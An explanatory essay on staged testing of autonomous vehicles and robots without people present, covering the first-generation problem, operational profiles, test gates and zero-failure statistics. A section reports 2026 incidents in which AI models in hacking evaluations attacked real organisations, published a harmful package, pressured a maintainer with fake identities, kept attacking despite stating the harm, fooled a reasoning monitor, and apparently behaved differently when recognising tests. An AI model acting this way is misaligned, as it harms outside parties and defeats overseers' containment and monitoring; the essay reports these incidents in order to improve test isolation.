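# Testing autonomous systems in stages without people as evidence that they are safe to deploy

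## What is staged testing without people meant to show?

Staged testing without people is a way of finding out how dangerous an autonomous machine is before it works near anyone. The machine may be a driverless car, a delivery robot or an armed military vehicle. Engineers first test it in a human-free environment, meaning a simulator, a closed course or an empty range where its failures cannot hurt anybody. They make the tests harder at each stage, and the machine operates around the public only at the end.

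The UN regulation on automated driving described by UN News (2026) requires a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must support its case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials. The philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and the roboticist George Bekey made a moral argument for the same sequence much earlier, for robots in war. In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, they argued that there is a duty to test an autonomous robot at length where no people are present. They held that a military may deploy the robot once its mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

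### The first-generation problem

Lin and colleagues came to testing by asking who gets to decide that a risk is acceptable. They rejected leaving it to each soldier, because civilians bear much of the risk without having chosen it and because fears of risk vary so much from person to person. They also considered asking what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would believe. That would need either a robot with trustworthy judgement in the field or a human supervisor, and a supervisor with a kill switch can step in only after something has gone wrong. They settled on what they call the objective standard, which requires evidence or expert testimony about the risk.

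People usually learn how dangerous a new machine is from the people it has hurt, so its risk seems measurable only after its first users or bystanders have borne it. This is the first-generation problem. Lin and colleagues write that nobody may deploy a military robot without some idea of the danger to civilians, yet, paradoxically, it may take "the first deaths" to find out how large that danger is. They had in mind a recent case from October 2007, when a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14.

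Medicine handles a similar problem through consent. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, observe that even in the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic it would have seemed grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine and test its safety afterwards. A vaccine trial does expose people to an unknown risk, but they are volunteers who know that they are in a trial. Lin and colleagues accept that civilians in a war zone have not volunteered, and add that the laws of war do not even entitle them to know what risk they run. Whether it is moral to use the robot therefore has to depend on the size of the risk. Using it is immoral if it endangers civilians more than human soldiers would, and nobody knows before the first deployment whether it does.

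In a civilian example, Uber was testing autonomous cars on public roads in Arizona in 2018 when one struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian crossing the road. Millar and Heppner recount that the software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver was distracted. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, on the grounds that it might make the car behave erratically. An investigation brought this to light after her death. In remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *Future Safety of Autonomous Vehicles Highlighted at Conference*, Lin later compared the rollout of driverless cars to rushing a drug to market before anyone fully knows its dangers. Entrepreneur reported that he regarded tests on public roads as "human-subject research" that should perhaps go before an ethics board first.

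Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its risks from that experience. He grants that simulations and laboratory work help, but argues that large uncertainties often shrink only after society has begun to use the technology, which makes its introduction a social experiment even if nobody intends one. He traces this difficulty to David Collingridge's control dilemma, in which nobody knows a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and it may be too entrenched to change by the time its effects are clear.

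### The argument of 2008

Lin and colleagues wrote that there is an obligation to test robots in "artificial and human-free environments" before risking any contact with people. The testing must be thorough, realistic and varied. The robot has to pass a series of increasingly difficult tests, and civilians come into contact with it only after a long regimen of training and inspection. Lin and colleagues expected this to give rational confidence that the robot would make fewer horrible mistakes than humans in similar situations, though it might still make some in the confusion of battle. In their view, deployment becomes acceptable as soon as testing indicates that the robot's mistakes are on average "no worse than (or better than) the typical human soldier", and deploying a robot that fails the tests may be immoral.

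The reasoning rests on five premises, which the report does not set out as a list:

1. Evidence should decide whether a machine's risk is acceptable.
2. Evidence about a new machine's risk normally costs someone harm.
3. Testing without people produces evidence and avoids that cost.
4. The results carry over to places where people are present.
5. A machine that matches the typical human is safe enough to use.

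Support for these claims is uneven. Lin and colleagues argue for evidence as the standard by ruling out the alternatives, and the South African cannon is adequate support for the claim that people can be harmed while evidence is gathered. Testing without people spares people almost by definition, as long as no one enters the closed course. In support of matching the typical human, Lin and colleagues argue that soldiers also find it hard to tell fighters from civilians, and they see no clear reason to hold a machine to a standard that no soldier has met. They also think waiting could do harm, because introducing robots earlier might save soldiers' lives and reduce war crimes.

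The argument depends most on the claim that results carry over, but that claim gets the least support. In the 2008 report, its support rests almost entirely on the word "realistic". If the claim is false, the first-generation problem returns, because people would again learn the robot's risk from injuries to the first civilians who meet it.

### The terms of measurement

Calling one set of mistakes "on average no worse" than another means comparing two rates, which requires defining some terms. For example, a driverless van that delivers groceries in a small town might occasionally scrape a parked car.

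*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which one counts failures. It could be deliveries for the van, and miles, hours or decisions to fire for other machines. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If the van scrapes 12 cars in 20,000 deliveries, its estimated failure rate is 6 per 10,000 deliveries.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the designers built the system for. Here, that might be the streets of this town in daylight, below 30 miles an hour and without snow. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft UN rules by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must describe about this domain, including geographic limits, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

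The *operational profile* adds how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, put the relation neatly: the design domain is like an operational profile that lacks the frequencies. Suppose 95% of the van's deliveries are on wide streets, where it scrapes a car once in 10,000 deliveries, and 5% are in narrow lanes, where it does so once in 100. The overall rate is

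0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 6 per 10,000. Move the same van to an old town where 30% of deliveries are in narrow lanes, and the rate becomes 0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.00307, about 31 per 10,000. Nothing in the van has changed, and it scrapes five times as many cars.

The *human benchmark* is the failure rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions, which here means van drivers on the same rounds in the same weather. If they scrape 10 cars per 10,000 deliveries in the first town, the autonomous van has a lower failure rate there. That figure can't be used to judge the van in the old town, because narrow lanes are presumably harder for human drivers too.

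A rate also needs a definition of failure. Where lives are at stake, the most important failures are *serious incidents*, which kill or badly injure someone, or would have done so if people had been present. Tests without people can only produce the second kind, so testers have to work out what would have happened.

### Finding faults and estimating a rate

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects in the situations most likely to cause trouble, so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, the tester gives the software the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and watches for failures. Both find some defects, but only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of how often the software will fail afterwards. Debug testers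 choose cases for their difficulty, so the failure rate in their tests has no fixed relation to the failure rate in service.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two to driving practice and a driving examination. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol, under conditions meant to resemble ordinary driving, to decide whether the learner may drive alone. Zhao adds that the comparison concerns only purpose, since a short examination route is not a statistical sample of a lifetime's driving.

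The number of defects fixed can be a misleading measure of safety. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. (A 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives the share as over 60%, which doesn't change the point.) Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix defects for months and leave the machine about as dangerous as before.

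For driverless cars, the distinction roughly matches the one between testing on chosen scenarios and accumulating miles. Zhao and colleagues place scenario tests, which focus on dangerous situations, closer to debugging. They consider mileage better suited to deciding whether to accept a system, though demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take millions or billions of miles. The match is inexact because ordinary driving also exposes defects, sometimes more efficiently than chosen scenarios do, and scenario tests can support an estimate if the testers know how often each scenario occurs in real driving and weight the results accordingly.

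The 2008 argument therefore has a gap. A series of ever harder tests is like driving practice, but the condition for deployment, mistakes no worse on average than a soldier's, can only be shown by an examination. Even then, "on average" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the operational profile to average over. The report uses "first-generation problem" in two senses that match the two aims. In its discussion of acceptable risk, the problem is that nobody can measure the danger in advance. In its later list of technical challenges, the problem is that a first version contains errors that engineers correct in the next. Such errors do little harm in internet software but may be fatal in robots. Hard tests on an empty range can do much to reduce the errors, but measuring the danger requires tests that represent real use.

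### The doubts of Lin, Bekey and Abney

In the same list of technical challenges, Lin and colleagues raise two doubts about testing. First, test environments may differ substantially from battlefields, which are more complex and less structured, and where nobody can anticipate every contingency. Second, a robot's program may run to millions of lines of code, too many for any test phase to cover all its possible uses. Users still find new errors in ordinary software that was tested extensively before release. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) repeats both points. Its passage on the first-generation problem recommends rigorous testing before deployment but does not mention human-free environments.

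The doubt about complex software is the less damaging of the two. It defeats any attempt to certify a robot as free of error, but the argument requires only a failure rate no higher than a soldier's, and a tester can estimate the robot's rate from a sample of uses. Judging by Adams's figures, a program may even keep a great many undiscovered faults and still fail rarely. Complexity does make the sample expensive to collect when the failures of interest are very rare.

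The difference between test settings and battlefields is a harder problem, because a larger sample does not solve it. Zhao notes that a test profile that departs from the operational profile can bias the estimate, and ten times as many runs under the same unrepresentative conditions would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Lin and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, confining the first combat robots to zones of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled. More generally, Van de Poel argues that because we cannot anticipate every effect of a new technology, society should introduce it gradually, watch for unforeseen effects and correct course, under ethical conditions adapted from those for research on human subjects. On that view, the first use among people is still an experiment, however much testing without people came before it.

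## How are the stages set up, and what happens when a closed test is not closed?

Lin and colleagues quote a 2007 plan in which the US Department of Defense foresaw a patient "crawl-walk-run" approach to armed unmanned systems. Builders of driverless cars and robots take a similar approach. Each level of testing is called a *stage*, and the conditions a machine must meet before moving on are called a *gate*. Programmes differ, but a typical one begins with simulation and bench tests of the real hardware. The machine then moves to a closed course and an empty range. After that, it works among people, first with a safety operator and then alone in limited use.

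### From the simulator to the street

In simulation, engineers run the grocery van's driving software in a computer model of the town. The model includes streets, weather, traffic and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. The engineers record collisions, near misses and the distance the van keeps from other road users. Since nothing can break, they can repeat one crossing ten thousand times with small changes of speed and light. A sensible gate requires the software to pass every scenario on a list fixed beforehand, including each one that an earlier version failed. But the model contains only what its builders put into it. If nobody modelled low sun on a wet camera lens, the software can pass every run and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a bright morning after rain.

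The next stage is *hardware-in-the-loop* testing. Engineers put the van's computer on a bench, perhaps with the brakes and steering motors, and feed it artificial sensor signals. They measure whether it issues each command on time when it is hot and busy, and they pull out cables to test how it responds. Software that worked well on an office machine may respond a fifth of a second late on the van's computer, and at 30 miles an hour the van covers nearly three metres in that time. Passing the gate might require every command to arrive on time and every disconnected part to lead to a safe stop. Because the signals are artificial, these tests cannot show whether a camera mists up or a radar picks up reflections from a metal fence.

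Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, thinks bench tests and structured lists of test cases work well for robots that a person steers remotely or that imitate recorded demonstrations. He builds such tests for a humanoid robot at Figure AI. He thinks listing cases stops working for robots that learn by trial and error, because they can behave in more ways than anyone could list. For those robots he would rely on large-scale random simulation, deliberately hostile conditions and a formal specification of what the robot must never do. This is a practitioner's opinion, offered without data, but it identifies a limit on any gate that consists of a list.

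The whole vehicle first moves on a closed course, where targets such as dummies on a motor-driven sled stand in for people. Testers measure how far away the vehicle detects the dummy, where it stops, and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. To move to the next stage, the vehicle might have to stop short of the dummy in all of 50 repeats at each speed, by day and by night.

Waymo, the driverless-car company that began as a Google project, built a mock town on a former air force base in California to test its cars. Testers there can repeatedly stage situations that they might wait months to meet on the road. They also copy situations from the course into the simulator and vary them, so they can use what they learn in each stage in the other. For some of the early surprises, staff jumped out of portable toilets at the roadside. A course with staff on foot still has people on it, even though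 it is closed to the public. Replacing the staff with dummies removes the people but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a dummy on a sled never hesitates or waves the vehicle through.

*Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Moore, 2012) describes a standard set of tests for smaller ground robots that the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The set includes stairs, ramps and fields of uneven steps that simulate rubble. Other tests measure how well the robot's cameras find things in light and darkness, how far its radio reaches and how long its battery lasts. Developers can use equivalent test beds in the United States, Germany and Japan, or build much of the equipment themselves. In 2007, bomb squads in the Washington area used results from an early version of the tests to choose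 two robot models for a joint $1 million purchase.

These tests can show a buyer which robot climbs better. They measure separate abilities, often with a person at the controls, and do not estimate how often a robot would fail on a real call-out. Estimating that rate would require an operational profile of call-outs.

On an empty range, the van drives at full speed for hours. Some faults appear only with speed, heat or time, such as brakes fading, memory filling up, or a radio link dropping out behind a hill. Testers cause other faults deliberately, for example by blocking the satellite signal. The gate should cover the protective equipment as well as the vehicle, so the van has to stay inside its boundary and stop every time someone tells it to. Tests on an empty range can show almost nothing about how the van behaves around people.

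Once the van drives on real streets with a safety operator aboard, the tests involve people. Testers count how often the operator takes over, and they can replay each case in the simulator to see whether a collision would have followed. Kolhar recommends recording and reviewing every human intervention as a possible sign of a weakness in the robot. The count alone is poor evidence for a gate, because a nervous operator takes over much more often than an inattentive one. In Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, the operator was distracted. Each takeover also prevents testers from seeing what the van would have done by itself.

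In limited use, a few vans work without an operator in a small area, perhaps only in dry weather. Their makers count actual collisions and complaints, and the gate determines how far the service may expand. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly advises organisations using AI agents to increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. Limited use does not reveal faults that occur only in snow or in another town, or faults too rare to show up in a small fleet.

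### Gates and repairs

Developers have reasons to make gates easy. Moore, an engineer who worked at a robot test site, observes that when a sponsor or buyer is watching, it is good business practice to show the robot's most reliable features and take no risks. Some developers ask for easier tests because the robot is not ready. The test then becomes a demonstration, so observers get a false impression of reliability and the designer learns little. Setting the conditions before the run, and having someone outside the development team apply them, would remove some of the pressure to make tests easy.

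A gate that relies on a single risk score can also mislead. Engineers often rank faults by risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Kolhar points out that a catastrophic fault with scores of 10, 1 and 1 gets the same number, 10, as a minor but hard-to-detect fault with scores of 1, 1 and 10. A gate that lets through every fault below 20 would pass both. Where a machine can kill, the gate needs a separate limit for severe faults, whatever their risk priority number.

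A machine that is repaired at a late stage has to go back to earlier ones. Suppose the van keeps braking for plastic bags while it is on real streets with its operator. Engineers make the software wait until it is more certain of an obstacle before it brakes. The van no longer brakes for the bags, but it may now brake too late for a child in a pale raincoat. The earlier crossings in the simulator and on the closed course all tested the old software. They count as evidence about the new version only if the change could not have affected them, and here it plainly could. The new version therefore has to repeat the crossings before it returns to the street. Uber made a change of this kind when it switched off its car's emergency braking, which stopped a nuisance but also removed a protection.

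The repair determines how many stages the machine must repeat. A stronger camera bracket may require repeating only the course and range tests, while a new braking rule requires repeating every stage. Simulated runs can be repeated overnight, but range tests take weeks, which is one reason to find faults early. Moore similarly argues for frequent testing during design, because it exposes false assumptions before changes become too expensive.

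A robot that keeps learning after deployment makes this harder. Kolhar describes such a system as continuously rewriting its own policy, the rules it uses to choose what to do. The version in use may no longer be the one that passed the gate. He proposes specifying mathematically what the learning process may change, and verifying those limits as well as testing the robot. He says the hardest part in practice is agreeing, before testing begins, on what "safe exploration" means for a particular robot.

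### How testers keep people out of harm's way

The simplest protection is distance. If the van loses control at speed *v*, *t* seconds pass before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow it at a rate *a*, it stops after a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

With a delay of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, *d* is about 28 metres at 30 miles an hour and 87 metres at 60. Doubling the speed roughly triples the distance, so an exclusion zone that was large enough on the closed course may be too small on the range. The formula also holds only if the brakes work. If they might fail, the zone has to extend as far as the van could roll, or end at something solid enough to stop it. For a gun, the zone has to cover the range of the shells in every direction the barrel can point.

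Testers can also set a geographic limit in software, so that the van compares its position with a map and stops at the edge. This guards well against wrong turnings, but it is unreliable when the van's positioning is faulty, because the van may then miscalculate its distance from the edge. A stop system should therefore be independent of the van, with its own battery and radio. It should cut the power directly and halt the van if the signal is lost.

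A stop system offers much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the system that drives the van. Suppose the van strays from its course once in 100 runs and the stop system fails once in 1,000 uses. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide once in 100,000 runs. But if both systems share a battery that dies once in 10,000 runs, leaving the van rolling with no way to stop it, the van escapes about ten times as often. Each system may still look just as reliable when engineers test it separately.

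Keeping people at a distance does not protect them from software that acts through computer networks, so testers have to close a test of such software by removing its connections to the outside. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends limiting what an AI agent may do, giving it short-lived passwords that operators can revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards.

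Any of these protections can fail unnoticed, so testers need to check them. On a range, someone has to look for stray walkers and trigger the stop system before the run. On a network, someone has to try to reach the internet from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails.

### The South African gun

In 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground. The 35-millimetre gun, one of several firing in the exercise, swung away from its target and fired along the line of guns beside it. Journalists initially suspected its computer, but the military's inquiry later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure that had gone unnoticed.

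This was a training exercise with crews at the guns, so it was never a test without people. Its organisers relied on an assumption common to firing ranges, that people beside and behind a gun are safe. That assumption holds only while the barrel points where the crew has aimed it. The soldiers' safety therefore depended on the same machine that could kill them working correctly. A solid block that limits how far the barrel can turn, by contrast, works even when the aiming mechanism fails.

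The gun was also of a type that armies had used for decades. A design's long record is weak evidence about whether one particular gun has a broken part, so testers who want to rule that out have to inspect each machine.

### AI models that reached real systems

The two breaches of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. The testers gave an AI model a simulated network, asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and left it to work for hours without help. Such a network is the software counterpart of an empty range, because its companies and employees are fictional. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the model could do.

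In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but they did not need to escape because the connection had been left open. This happened through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, and neither company knew about it. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed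 in about an hour.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic listed several checks that could have prevented them or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed because the company did not know that those runs also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January breach had gone undetected for about seven months, so a team's record of no harm may only mean that it did not look outside the test environment.

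Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to think everything they encountered was simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing the task. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not change Mythos 5's actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

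One of its findings concerns a new automated monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. The monitor would have failed for the same reason as the model, so, as with the shared battery, it was not an independent safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

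The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a breach during testing in which it had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 explains that the access was meant to let models download tools and work under the conditions of a capable human attacker. The testers ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

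Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the problem occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). The only other case was in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have pushed the models towards other methods. AISI does not think this fully explains the conduct, because it also occurred when the instructions were sound.

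AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Similarly, a fence on a vehicle range that holds a slow prototype may not hold a faster one. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the alarm came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. For up to three days, people outside the test had been protected mainly by their own caution. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

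### AISI's replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had simply been unable to tell that the people were real. They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Long-running models work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added to it either statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or evidence suggesting this. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

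After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The order was therefore far more effective than the evidence, but still too unreliable to contain the model. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

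The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it recognised the replay as a test, and systems that behave differently when tested are a problem for every stage before real use. The replays were also simulations, so a model that treated the people in them as simulated was correct. Anthropic had the same problem with its own reconstruction, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. These percentages are poor estimates of what the models would do elsewhere. The 16 additions are more informative, because they changed what the model said about the harm but not what it did, so testers cannot assume that a system will stay within a test's limits just because it can state them.

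AISI (2026) drew a similar conclusion in a post on the investigation, writing that its own test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing its test design. Testers now have to justify each request for internet access. They may still request it quite often, since real attackers have the internet and a model without it may show less than it can do.

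## How much testing without a failure would match a human error rate?

In the closed-course example, the van had to stop short of a dummy in all 50 runs to pass the gate. A van that hits the dummy in one run out of 20 on average would pass about one time in 13. A clean record rules out failure rates above some level, and that level falls as the number of runs increases.

### The zero-failure formula

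Suppose a machine fails with probability *F* on each trial, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *F*, two with probability (1 − *F*)², and *n* with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Testers turn this into a confidence level,

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ,

which is the chance that a machine with failure rate *F* would have failed at least once by now. When *C* reaches 95%, a machine that bad or worse has at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Testers who see a clean record then say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than *F*. This value of *F* is the *upper confidence bound*.

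Solving for the number of trials gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*). At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, and for small *F* the denominator is about −*F*. So *n* is about 3/*F*, and the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%. As a check, a machine with a 1% failure rate has no failures in 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The van's 50 clean repeats give a weaker bound of about 6%.

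How far to trust a machine that passes the 300-trial test depends partly on what there was reason to believe about it beforehand. Suppose developers submit 1,000 prototypes, of which 990 fail on average once in 100 trials and 10 never fail. About 49 of the bad ones pass by luck along with the 10 good ones, so more than 80% of the machines that pass are bad. The test still stops about 95% of the bad machines, as its confidence level implies, but that level is not the probability that a machine that passed is good enough.

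Good machines will often fail this test too. Passing would establish that a machine fails at most once in 100 trials, but a machine with half that failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than 1 in 100.

Testers also cannot simply continue after a failure. With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. A test planned to allow one failure would need about 470 trials to show a failure rate below 1%. Extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a machine that fails too often another chance to pass, so the stated confidence is no longer correct. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the zero-failure formula also sets the driving distance in ISO 21448, an international standard for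 the safety of automated driving. If a hazardous event occurs before the end, the developer may not extend the test. If the event is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test.

### Matching human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Crashes killed 32,719 people on those roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars kill no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The distance would fall to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, and rise to more than 420 million at 99%.

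A fleet that is safer than human drivers would often still have a death within 275 million miles. If it were 20% safer, it would have only about a 9% chance of avoiding one. If it were ten times safer, the chance would be about 74%.

If deaths do occur, testers can estimate the rate from the count. A count of *x* independent events typically varies by about √*x*, so the margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96/√*x*. Reducing that margin to 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

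Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers. The answer depends on *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects an improvement that exists. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. To be 95% sure that a low count is not luck, the testers can accept no more than about 43 deaths. Because the safer fleet's expected count is at that limit, it would fail about half the time, so the test has 50% power. At 11 billion miles, the expected counts are about 124 and 99 and the limit is about 107, which gives the test 80% power. If the true improvement were 5%, the same power would require 215 billion miles.

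Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the test distances for them are much shorter. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence and the time their fleet of 100 cars would need to drive each distance.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
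| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is unrealistic for crashes because it assumes there are none. Google's test cars had already been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, in about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it has moved between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

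These figures show the scale of the first-generation problem. A road test with a good chance of revealing a 20% improvement would be expected to kill about 99 people. Human drivers would kill more over the same distance, but Lin and colleagues hoped to avoid having to collect this kind of evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving before release, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

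Fleets can now drive distances on this scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026. However, they drove those miles in service, with passengers aboard and pedestrians around. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

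Matching the human error rate takes much less testing where people make mistakes often. If soldiers wrongly fired in one of every 1,000 decisions (an invented figure), 3,000 independent and realistic decisions without an error would be enough to show that a system matched them, and a test range could stage that many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar point about surgery, where people are known to fail fairly often and even a moderately reliable robot might reduce the risk. The arithmetic alone therefore does not defeat the 2008 argument, but it does mean that nobody can say how much testing is enough without knowing the human error rate and the unit of exposure it is measured in.

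### Aircraft software and the papers of 1993

Aviation engineers ran into the same difficulty long before. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at the same time. At an average of 25 miles an hour, human driving on American roads results in one death in about 3.7 million hours, so a car that only has to match human drivers faces a much less strict requirement than an airliner.

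Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating. Programs get more reliable as programmers remove bugs, and *reliability growth models* project this trend forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

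Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year. They had data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves those that very rarely cause failures, like the ones Adams found. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that a repair had not introduced a worse fault except to run the software for a long time afterward.

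They also worked out what a clean run says about the future. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. Likewise, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion. Shorter forecasts need much less testing, which is the idea behind the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the chance of any failure stays below a chosen limit.

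Readers later thought the two had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that they had proposed no such limit and thought it absurd to apply one to every system. Since 1993, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts then shift to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure (the *test oracle*) is right. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, over 36 times the distance that Kalra and Paddock required. But simulated miles without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator.

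### Starting with some confidence

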